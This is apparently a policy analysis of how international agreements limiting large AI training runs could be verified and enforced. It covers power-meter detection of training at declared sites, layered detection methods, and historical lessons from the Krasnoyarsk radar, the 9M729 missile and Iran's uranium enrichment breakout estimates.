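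Intelligence agencies can work at any stage and without the suspect's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than from its own inspections. Still, some arms control violations stayed hidden for years. Intercepted communications may reveal little about a training run, because its chips exchange most of their data inside the site. Vibration and noise sensors have to be close to a building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are not practical for searching a whole country.

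Large AI projects involve many people who could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models, and these lists probably leave out builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. If, for illustration, each of 300 insiders had an independent 0.1% chance per month of revealing the project, the chance that at least one would do so in a given month would be 26%. With 30 insiders, it would be 3%. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. Regular private meetings with inspectors would give employees repeated chances to speak, but automating AI research could leave fewer people with anything to report.

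### Noticing training at a declared site

At a declared site, inspectors can measure what the chips are doing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a site that claims to run only small training jobs and inference, which is the use of finished models to answer users' requests. They tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal that a large training run had replaced the inference.

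During training, a site's power use rises and falls about once a second because the chips all calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power. Inference has no common cycle because the mix of requests keeps changing. The timing of the training cycle drifts because each step waits for the slowest chip, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency can lose track of it.

The researchers adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a drifting signal. It works on five-minute recordings:

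1. Divide the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Find the path through the frames that follows the strongest frequencies, with a penalty for jumping from one frequency to another.
4. Average the strength along that path, and flag the recording if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of recordings without a large training run exceed.

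When the operator did not try to hide, the method detected 96% to 100% of runs from a single recording, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A fixed-frequency test detected 98% with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second. An ordinary billing meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would be far too slow.

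A 1% false-alarm rate is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so every compliant site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the recordings. For each one, they calculate p, roughly the share of training-free recordings that score at least as high, and convert it into a factor:

factor = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A recording in the top 1% gives a factor of at least 5, while one that scores lower than almost all the others gives about 0.5. The inspectors multiply the factors as recordings come in, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. Without a large training run, each factor averages 1, and the chance that the product exceeds 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the inspectors watch. If five recordings in a row score in the top 1%, the product reaches at least 3,125, so an undisguised run could trigger the alarm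 in about 25 minutes. There were three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large run.

The researchers also tested eight ways of disguising the rhythm. From a single recording, the method still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of the 46 settings they tried. Against one of the two most effective disguises, the combined test detected 68% of runs within an hour, 95% within three hours and all of them within six. Against the other, it detected 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

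Assuming a constant detection rate can overstate how many runs are caught. If the test caught 44% of the remaining runs every hour, it would catch 97% within six hours rather than the actual 75%. The rate falls because the test catches the easier runs first. Of the 26 runs that escaped for a whole day, the evidence from 25 did not build up on average, so the test would not catch them however long it ran. Its chance of success therefore levels off below 90%.

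In a small experiment, the most effective way to disguise training from the meter increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. If the same increase applied to the Llama run on 10,000 H100s, the run would take 212 days instead of 110, giving other detection methods more time. But the experiment used a model with only 30 million weights, and the increase could be different for a large model.

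All these detection times come from simulations. The simulated training loads draw on published measurements, but the researchers designed the inference loads themselves and have not checked them against recordings from real sites. They simulated partial smoothing of a site's power use, but not energy storage large enough to flatten it completely, which would hide the training rhythm from the meter. Operators may install such storage for ordinary reasons. Inspectors could sometimes respond by placing meters closer to the chips.

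An alarm would not prove a violation, either. Some permitted work, such as processing requests in bulk, can have a similar rhythm. If the agreement allows small training runs, the meter may also detect those, and inspectors cannot tell from the rhythm how large a run is. They could estimate its size from total energy use, but only roughly. The meter is therefore most useful at sites that have declared no substantial training.

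### Whether several methods fail together

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, any of which could in principle reveal a violation: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They describe the layers as largely independent. If each layer missed half of all violations and the misses were fully independent, the six together would miss 1.6%.

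Fewer layers protect against chips that a party hid before the agreement began, because inspectors cannot attach taps or meters to chips they have not found. Baker and colleagues would extend the technical layers to undeclared chips by tracking chips from the factory or by building servers that stop working if someone uses them to break the rules. These measures work best for new hardware. For existing chips, inspectors would have to trace who bought them and where they went.

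That leaves whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which all depend heavily on people who know about the project. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator could hinder these layers by involving only a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group. If, for example, each layer detects 80% of projects with poor secrecy and 20% of projects with good secrecy, and half of all projects are of each kind, each layer detects 50% overall. Three independent layers with that detection rate would miss 12.5% of projects, but these three would miss 26%, because projects with good secrecy tend to evade all of them.

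These methods also share a weakness, which is that a small site is harder to recognise in both satellite images and power records, and has fewer employees who might talk. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the images and the records as independent. A building that looks ordinary from above may indeed have a suspicious electricity bill, but the two methods are not fully independent, because small size weakens both.

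Dependencies between detection methods can also help inspectors, because a violator who hides from one method may become more exposed to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data centre, which would be hard to see by satellite but might require one of the few companies with experience of building them. Any unusual construction is likely to involve more people who could reveal it.

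The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that layered detection methods work well against a violator who needs to stay secret, because a single failure of secrecy is enough to expose it. Cheating is deterred if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. This is a good argument for using several imperfect methods, but only if each has a real chance of detecting the project. For example, adding a tenth satellite will not help much if the building looks like a warehouse in all the satellite images.

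A violator can also choose where to cheat. Baker and colleagues conclude that the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of being detected on the least guarded route. Even if power meters caught 87% of disguised runs at declared sites, a violator with a hidden site could train there instead.

### From a first signal to a finding

The first signal is often weak. If an image classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads. Analysts would have to check these against other evidence before accusing anyone.

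When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspect site or organisation more closely, and then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA sometimes responds to an unexplained discrepancy by having a facility's whole inventory recounted, which is slow and expensive.

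Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a suspect site. The accused party may dispute the evidence or delay the visit, particularly if the site also contains military secrets. An agreement could reduce this delay by treating refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can already presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding something.

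Governments may also need to know who is responsible. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it. A cloud company may not know what a customer is training, and a company may break the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. If they failed to report one that they could reasonably have noticed, the other parties could treat them as complicit.

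Neither Baker and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how long these steps would take, but even a moderate delay can matter more than how soon the first signal arrives. In the earlier example of a 110-day run and a 30-day response, a 60-day inquiry would cut the chance of stopping the run from 55% to 18%, because the signal would have to arrive in the first 20 days.

If a meter at a declared site raised an alarm on the first day, inspectors would still have enough time for the same 60-day inquiry. But if better algorithms had shortened the run to 37 days, inspectors would have only about six days to reach a finding. Raising the alarm a few hours sooner would barely help. Baker and colleagues similarly note that very fast detection is of limited value if clarification and political decisions take days.

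They also suggest that, in extreme cases, inspectors could demand that an operator switch off a suspect cluster while they investigate. The run would then make no progress during the inquiry, however long it took. Such pauses would be expensive for an innocent operator, so the parties would agree to them only if the false-alarm rate was low. Pauses would also work only where inspectors can check that the chips are off. At a hidden site, training can continue until the other parties work out what the building is and gain access to it, or decide to act without access.

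## The Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile

Even with good evidence of a violation, governments must still decide how to respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in a 1961 article, "After Detection – What?", that a state will cheat despite near-certain detection if it expects to discourage, evade or absorb the reaction. The dates of two breaches of treaties between Washington and Moscow, one involving a Soviet radar and the other a Russian missile, provide a test of his argument.

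### Why detection may not deter

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a paper for the US research institute RAND, Iklé wrote that the risk of detection deters violators only if they fear that the consequences will outweigh the gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains why Iklé doubted that the consequences would be severe.

The injured government may value its long-term policies more than punishing a past violation. It needs public support, so its evidence has to look authoritative and impartial. World opinion may turn against the violator, but people soon lose interest. Economic sanctions are hard to keep up, and they worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones. International organisations can help maintain the pressure, but a violator can exploit their weaknesses.

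Iklé divided military responses into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Suppose a violator gains G if nobody responds in time, loses L if somebody does, and expects a timely response with probability p. Cheating pays on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L

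If the response only restores the balance, L is zero and a cheater can expect to gain unless a timely response is certain. In the earlier example with a 33% chance of a timely finding, the penalty would have to be about twice the gain to deter cheating. Iklé thought governments could credibly threaten such penalties only if they were visibly ready to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

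### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 was meant to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against long-range missiles. A network of large radars was the slowest part of such a defence to build. Each Soviet radar took about five to seven years to build and was too big to hide from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

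*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts the history of the Krasnoyarsk radar. The Soviet leadership reportedly decided in 1979 to build it near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, over 700 km from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Construction began in 1981 or 1982, by American estimates. US intelligence did not discover the site until July 1983, probably because it had no particular reason to search that region. The larger of the two main buildings eventually stood 82 metres tall.

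Soviet planners apparently expected the Americans to find the radar. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), drawing on the account of two former Soviet arms control experts, reports that the Defence Ministry and the General Staff preferred a cheaper inland site to a permitted one at Norilsk. Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure. Former officials say the government knew that building inland would break the treaty but thought the United States would treat the breach as a technicality. If so, the case fits Iklé's argument, because the planners expected discovery but gave little weight to the reaction.

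Within a few months, the United States raised the matter in the treaty's dispute commission. The Soviet delegation answered that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge compliance until it was operating. In January 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty. In February 1985, it dropped the words "almost certainly".

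US agencies agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose. Defence Department officials thought it could help direct interceptors in a nationwide defence. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 judged it poorly suited to that, and thought construction was not far enough along to count as a violation. NATO allies accepted that the radar was illegal but were unimpressed by the warnings about a nationwide defence.

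Soviet officials knew that their public explanation was false. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty. The government still spent almost three more years trying to trade the radar for American concessions. It offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain. In July 1988, it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States observed the treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. The United States insisted on unconditional dismantling. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face" for both sides.

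American pressure was persistent but did the Soviet Union little harm. In May 1986, President Reagan abandoned his policy of observing the limits in SALT II, an unratified treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, but he took no action aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987, he called compliance an essential condition for future agreements, but he signed a new one nine months later. By August 1988, the administration was again refusing to conclude new treaties on strategic weapons while the radar stood. It was also considering declaring a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

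In September 1989, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar unconditionally. A month later, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted that the radar clearly violated the ABM Treaty. He defended the decision to dismantle it, saying this would save the treaty and open the way to a strategic arms agreement (Los Angeles Times, 1989). The first evidence of dismantling came only in May 1990, according to *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (Los Angeles Times, 1990). By February 1993, the larger building was down from 19 storeys to five.

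Koch and colleagues credit both American firmness and Gorbachev's wish for closer relations with the West. They accept that an unreformed Soviet government might have held out longer.

### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Inspections were due to end about 13 years after it took effect, so they were over before the 9M729 violation began.

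The most detailed official account, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (late 2018), dates the start of covert development to probably the mid-2000s and the first tests to the late 2000s. The treaty let Russia test a longer-range missile from a fixed land launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia flew the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could look legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of prohibited range.

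The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* supplies most of the later dates:

- **2008:** US officials had identified activities that worried them.
- **Late 2011:** The Obama administration began to inform members of Congress.
- **2013:** It raised the issue with Russia.
- **July 2014:** The State Department publicly declared a violation, without describing the missile or the evidence.
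- **November 2016:** The treaty's compliance commission met and made no progress.
- **December 2016:** Russia deployed the missile, according to press reports.
- **December 2017:** The Trump administration announced economic measures against entities involved in making the missile, along with research on an American equivalent that would stay within the treaty.
- **October 2018:** President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw.
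- **February 2019:** The United States gave the required six months' notice, and both countries suspended their participation.
- **June 2019:** NATO defence ministers agreed to press Russia to comply before the notice expired, and to consider defensive and conventional military measures if it did not.
- **August 2019:** The withdrawal took effect.

Russia denied the violation throughout. It did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published the missile's designation in late 2017, and then claimed that the range was under 480 km.

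### How long each stage took

| Interval | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first detection | About 1–2 years | About 3 years |
| First detection to public finding | 6 months to a qualified finding, 19 months to a firm one | About 6 years |
| Public finding to effective response | From the firm finding, 2 years 8 months to a halt in construction and 5 years 3 months to dismantling | 5 years to withdrawal, which left the missile in place |

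The halt in construction is the earliest response that could count as effective, because an unfinished radar could neither give warning nor guide interceptors. Its date is uncertain because a Soviet official said in July 1988 that work had stopped in October 1987, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* gives October 1988, which would add a year to that interval.

The US withdrawal in 2019 did not stop or offset the missile violation. Russia had several battalions of 9M729s by then. It has since expanded its intermediate-range arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. Withdrawal freed the United States to build similar weapons, which Iklé would have called a restorative measure, but that takes time too. In October 2021, the US military tested a replacement for one of its ground-launched missiles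 beyond 499 km, the maximum range in the original design. The test came more than seven years after the public finding of a violation, and one test is far from an offsetting force.

The consequences of delay also depended on how much the violator still had to do. A nationwide missile defence needs interceptors and guidance radars as well as early warning, so the Soviet Union would have been years from a working system even with the Krasnoyarsk radar complete. The United States therefore had time to respond slowly. Russia arguably achieved breakout with the 9M729 when it deployed the missile in December 2016, about eight years after the first concerns and 29 months after the public finding. The United States had time to act before then but did not find a response that changed Russia's behaviour.

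Both cases are probably slower than average, because Koch and colleagues chose violations that lasted for years so that they could follow how each side's behaviour changed. Governments have sometimes answered suspected weapons programmes much faster with military force. Still, of the four cases Koch and colleagues studied, only the radar ended in a peaceful return to compliance.

### Why the responses took years

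Ambiguous evidence slowed both findings. Satellite photographs showed where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood, so the argument was about its purpose. For the missile, analysts had to establish its range from separate tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) suggested that US agencies had disagreed about the range for years, or that the early flights had stayed within the limit. This was informed guesswork, written four years before the official account of the tests.

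Governments also have reasons to withhold evidence. When American officials confronted Russia about the missile, Russia asked for more details to learn how they had detected it. The United States kept the missile's designation secret for over three years after the public finding, presumably in part to protect its sources. During that time, Russia could deny that any such missile existed, and outsiders had little evidence to test the denial.

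Secrecy is especially harmful when a government needs its allies to agree. Roberts reports that many US allies came to distrust American evidence after the Reagan administration failed to substantiate claims that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons. He adds that disputing evidence can be more convenient than acting on it. Allies had little influence over the radar dispute because they were not parties to the ABM Treaty. Koch and colleagues doubt that, if the allies had been parties, they would have insisted for more than six years that the radar be dismantled.

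The wish to save a treaty can delay a response even when nobody doubts the evidence. Iklé had predicted this conflict between responding to a violation and long-term policy. The Obama administration considered the INF Treaty good for American and allied security, and wanted Russia back in compliance. An article in the National Interest (2014) warned that leaving in haste would hurt the United States and its allies more than Russia. It recommended better detection and tracking of cruise missiles in Eastern Europe, which would have reduced the benefit of cheating while keeping the treaty.

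Finally, the violations did not seem urgent, and a slow response is easier to understand if each further month of violation appears to change little. In early 2017, shortly after the first deployments, the incoming Defence Secretary, James Mattis, said the missile gave Russia no "significant military advantage". By October 2018, he was calling the situation "untenable".

### Whether AI violations would get a faster response

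Construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar stopped 51 months after its discovery, going by the earlier of the two dates for the halt. To stop a covert repeat of Meta's Llama run on 10,000 H100s, governments would have to complete the same steps in under 110 days, 14 times as fast as in the radar dispute, even if they discovered the run on its first day. To stop a three-year research programme before it ended, they would have to be about 1.4 times as fast, again with discovery on the first day.

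Greater urgency could shorten the process considerably. A government that thought a rival was weeks from a decisive AI advantage would have much more reason to act than one facing an unfinished radar. But it would first have to believe that the hidden model would be that capable, and outsiders can't test a model they can't access. Baker wrote in 2023 that states were likely to accept less costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI security was a fairly low priority, though he expected the difference might shrink as the risks became more pressing. If governments became alarmed only after a violator deployed its model, just as Mattis used stronger language after the missile was deployed, they would be too late to interrupt the training run.

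Evidence of covert AI training would probably be harder to present. The Krasnoyarsk radar's location and direction were enough to establish a breach of the rule for early-warning radars, and others can measure how far a missile flies. But a data centre can look much the same from outside whether it is training a prohibited model or answering users' questions. Its operator could copy the Soviet argument that nobody can judge a facility before it has operated. Waiting for clearer evidence could mean waiting until the model was finished. If the best evidence came from an employee, publishing it might expose that person.

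The wording of an agreement can reduce this problem. The ABM Treaty's rule on location and direction was easy to check, but it did not cover radars for tracking objects in space, and the Soviet cover story relied on that gap. American negotiators had first sought the right to approve large radars built for other purposes, then advance notice of them, but the Soviet Union refused both. An AI agreement could treat any undeclared cluster above a certain size as a violation, whatever its use. The other parties would then have to prove only that such a cluster existed.

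Restoring the balance could be less attractive with AI than it was with missiles. Roberts points out that the United States would not answer Russian violations of the ban on biological weapons by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969. Parties to an AI agreement would have a similar problem if they believed the prohibited models were dangerous regardless of who trained them. Resuming their own training might offset the violator's lead, but it would create more of these models. It would also take months, so they might prefer to keep negotiating while the covert run continued.

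Koch and colleagues recommend that governments identify likely violations and choose their responses before signing an agreement, and that they avoid threats they are not prepared to carry out. They acknowledge that this is difficult, especially with many parties. When the ABM Treaty was signed, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely because detection seemed nearly certain. Advance planning could save much of the time between a finding and a response, but less of the time needed to establish the finding. For the 9M729, establishing the finding took about six of the eleven years between the first American concerns and the withdrawal.

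## Iran's enrichment programme, from discovery to restored sanctions

Governments estimated how quickly Iran could produce the material for a bomb, then negotiated to lengthen that time. The disputes between Washington and Moscow mainly show how slow a response can be, but Iran's case also includes estimates of how quickly the violator could act.

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235 (U-235), the kind of uranium atom that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235, fuel for most power reactors is 3–5%, and weapons-grade uranium is roughly 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium, so a state can do much of the work towards a bomb by making reactor fuel.

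### How the IAEA sets its inspection intervals

The IAEA bases its inspection intervals on two measures. A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into a weapon's metal parts. The table gives the current values from the IAEA's safeguards glossary and the target detection times from the glossary's 2001 edition. Highly enriched uranium is uranium with at least 20% U-235.

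| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Target detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or other compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

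These targets leave little or no time for a response. If a state diverted highly enriched uranium metal just after a monthly inspection, it could make the metal into weapon parts within ten days, almost three weeks before the inspectors came back. The remaining margin comes from steps not counted in conversion time, such as transporting the material and assembling the weapon. The IAEA also assumes that the state has already built the facilities it needs, tested its processes and made all the non-nuclear parts, so a less prepared state would take longer.

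An AI agreement could set inspection intervals for declared sites in the same way, by assuming that a violator has its data, software and training recipe ready. Repeating Meta's Llama run takes three years on 1,000 H100s, 110 days on 10,000 and 28 days on 40,000. Inspectors might therefore visit the smallest of these sites once a year, the middle one every three months and the largest every few weeks. If algorithms improved threefold a year, these intervals would have to shrink by two-thirds every year. The IAEA's conversion times, by contrast, are the same in the 2001 and 2022 editions of its glossary, because the chemistry has not changed.

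### How centrifuges and stock determine breakout time

In the debate about Iran, breakout time meant the time needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not the time to build the bomb itself. Ernest Moniz, the US Energy Secretary who helped negotiate the 2015 deal, describes an estimate based on the amount and type of uranium Iran already had and the number and type of its centrifuges. The inputs that Moniz lists fit together as follows:

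breakout time = enrichment work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

The enrichment work needed depends on the target as well as the starting stock. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), the American estimates assumed that one bomb takes around 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium.

The starting stock matters because most of the enrichment work comes early. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are U-235. To reach 3.5%, the centrifuges have to remove about 800 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% means removing another 165, reaching 60% another 23, and reaching 90% about 4 more. In separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, uranium at 3.5% is roughly 70% of the way to weapons grade, uranium at 20% is more than 90% of the way, and uranium at 60% is more than 98% of the way. With enough 60% material,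 a state could therefore break out over 50 times as fast as it could with natural uranium and the same centrifuges.

### Where the comparison with AI training holds

Halving the number of centrifuges doubles enrichment time, much as halving the number of chips doubles training time. At the pace Iran installed centrifuges from November 2011 to November 2013, putting 13,000 stored machines back into service would take over two years. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* reports that Iran installed slightly more than 5,000 in the first of those years and another 6,000 in the second. The expected delay helped persuade the Obama administration that removing centrifuges from service would lengthen breakout time even if Iran kept them. Storing AI chips would probably add less delay, given that xAI built a site with over 100,000 H100s in 122 days.

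Better centrifuges do more enrichment work per machine, just as faster chips do more computation. But enrichment has no equivalent of better algorithms, because the work needed to enrich 25 kg of uranium doesn't change over time.

A stock of enriched uranium is comparable to an existing model that a violator can train further. In both cases the remaining work can be a small share of the total, at about 1% for the Llama adaptation to South-East Asian languages and less than 2% for uranium already enriched to 60%. But nobody knows how much further training would make an existing model dangerous. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, and a state can dilute it or ship it abroad, but there is no equivalent for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Unlike uranium, a model also remains available after it is used.

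### From Natanz to the 2015 deal

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site under construction near Natanz. At the time, Iran had to give the IAEA a new facility's design only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as a state decides to build, which can give years more warning. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that Iran stopped applying this rule in February 2021. An AI agreement could also require parties to declare a data centre when they decide to build it. An undeclared building site would then be a violation even before any chips arrived.

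The UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006, four years and four months after the site became public. It adopted further resolutions up to 2010, but Iran kept adding centrifuges and had about 19,000 by 2014. Moniz estimated in April 2015 that Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in two to three months.

In July 2015, Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, the deal limited Iran to 6,104 installed centrifuges of its oldest type, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium for the next ten years. It also limited Iran's stock to 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to about 3.5%. These limits raised the estimated breakout time to more than a year.

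The limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium reinforced each other. Cutting the number of centrifuges from 19,000 to 5,060 reduces enrichment capacity by a factor of 3.75. If the earlier breakout estimate of two or three months counted all 19,000 and they worked equally well, this cut alone would have lengthened breakout to between 7.5 and 11 months. The smaller stock of enriched uranium accounted for the rest of the increase. JTA's *Moniz* (2015) reports Moniz's statement that the deal would cut this stock by 98%. The remaining 300 kg held at most about 10 kg of U-235, less than half of what a bomb requires, so Iran would have had to enrich much of the material for a bomb from natural uranium.

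The deal also restricted enrichment research, because better centrifuges would have shortened Iran's breakout time even if Iran kept to the limit on their number. In *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, Heinonen and Henderson considered Iran's work on advanced centrifuges as much of a concern as its stock of enriched uranium.

Under the same standard, a covert AI training run would have to take at least a year. The hidden stock could then be no larger than about 3,000 H100s for a repeat of Meta's Llama run, or about 40,000 for a run the size of Grok 4's. After one year of threefold algorithmic progress, these limits would fall to 1,000 and 13,000.

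The one-year estimate for Iran also covered only enrichment capacity that inspectors knew about. A secret plant would have needed its own estimate, and limits on declared centrifuges would have lengthened that plant's breakout time only by making it harder to divert machines and uranium to it. For covert AI training, the hidden stock of chips is the main concern from the start, and the parties must estimate its size before they can estimate breakout time.

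### Why one year, and whether it was enough

Heinonen and Henderson explain that Washington thought a year would be long enough to detect a violation and take diplomatic or military action. The figure seems to have come as much from bargaining as from calculation. Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) quotes Robert Einhorn, a former State Department adviser on arms control, as proposing at least 6 to 12 months. In April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry said the administration would try for more than a year but might settle for 6 to 12 months.

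Some critics thought a year was too short. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, made this case with Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, and the Iran scholar Ray Takeyh. Their article, which Derasat republished as *The Iran Time Bomb*, argues that several intelligence agencies and the Energy Department would first have to validate any sign of cheating. It could be months before the director of national intelligence was confident enough to present a case for action to the president, and diplomacy would take more time.

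Defenders of the deal replied that inspectors would detect a breakout attempt early. Moniz expected the verification system to give early warning. Einhorn later said that even six months would be enough time to respond to an open breakout, militarily if necessary, according to Iran International's *US Officials*.

The two sides were partly describing different violations. If Iran had expelled the inspectors and started enriching to 90% at Natanz, nobody would have needed months to interpret the evidence. A suspected secret plant, or a small excess that might have been an accident, would have required the slower process that Hayden and his co-authors described. A six-month delay, like the one between the discovery of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the first qualified finding, would have used up half of Iran's year before any response began.

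Covert AI training resembles the slower case, because its operator would avoid any open break with inspectors. Einhorn's six months would therefore be a poor guide to how much time the other parties need to detect the training and respond.

Another objection was that breakout time measured the wrong thing. Common Dreams criticised it as a political demand that could wreck the talks. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* says the figure had become a key test of the whole deal by the time of the debate in Congress. Breakout time does not show whether a government wants a bomb, and it leaves out the time needed to build one. Some opponents accepted the measure but complained that the one-year margin would last only a decade.

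The estimate is cautious because it leaves out the time needed to build a weapon, so the other parties would have had somewhat more than a year before Iran had a usable one. It is also practical to end the estimate when the material is ready, because enrichment takes large plants that inspectors can monitor, whereas a small team could do much of the remaining work in buildings that are hard to identify. The end of a training run is a sensible deadline for a similar reason.

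### The decline after 2018

President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in mid-2019. In February 2023, the US defence official Colin Kahl told Congress that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018.

Breakout would have taken 12 days, less than the IAEA's one-month target for detecting a diversion, so monthly inspections could have missed the whole process. Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost daily, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), a London-based Arabic newspaper. Such frequent visits could make detection nearly immediate, but governments would still have had less than two weeks to respond, which in practice ruled out almost everything except force.

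In February 2021, the IAEA also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, so it could no longer say how many Iran had. A breakout estimate based only on the machines at known sites would have missed any that Iran had sent elsewhere.

Returning to the old limits would not have restored the full year of breakout time. During talks on reviving the deal, US officials expected a breakout time under 12 months, and Einhorn pointed out that nobody could undo what Iran had learned since 2019. Iran could put its newer centrifuges in storage, but its engineers would still know how to build them. If an AI agreement lapsed for a few years, developers would likewise still know the training methods they had learned in that time, and they could put those methods back into use faster than Iran could put centrifuges back into use.

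### Inspections since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety. It last estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten significant quantities, and a total enriched uranium stockpile of 9,875 kg, more than 30 times the limit in the 2015 deal.

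By the end of July 2025, the IAEA was telling Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue under the one-month target. Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025) reported that in November, after five months without access, the agency described the check as "long overdue". By February 2026, inspectors had been back to every facility that the attacks had not damaged, except a power plant in the early stages of construction, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran had not let them into any of the damaged facilities.

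A second series of American and Israeli attacks began on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which they visited in June and September. In November 2026, the IAEA reported that it could not rule out diversion of nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and the United States had met Iran's conditions (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

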